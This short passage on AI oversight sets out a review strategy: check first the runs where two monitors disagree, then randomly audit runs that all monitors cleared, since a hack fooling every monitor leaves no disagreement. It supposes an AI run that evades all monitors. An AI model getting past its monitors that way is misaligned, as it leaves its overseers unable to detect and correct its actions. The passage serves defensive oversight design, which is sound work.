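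When people have little time for review, it makes sense to start with runs where two different monitors disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. But a hack that fools both monitors produces no disagreement, so people also have to read some of the runs that every monitor cleared. They have to pick these at random, since nothing distinguishes the bad ones.
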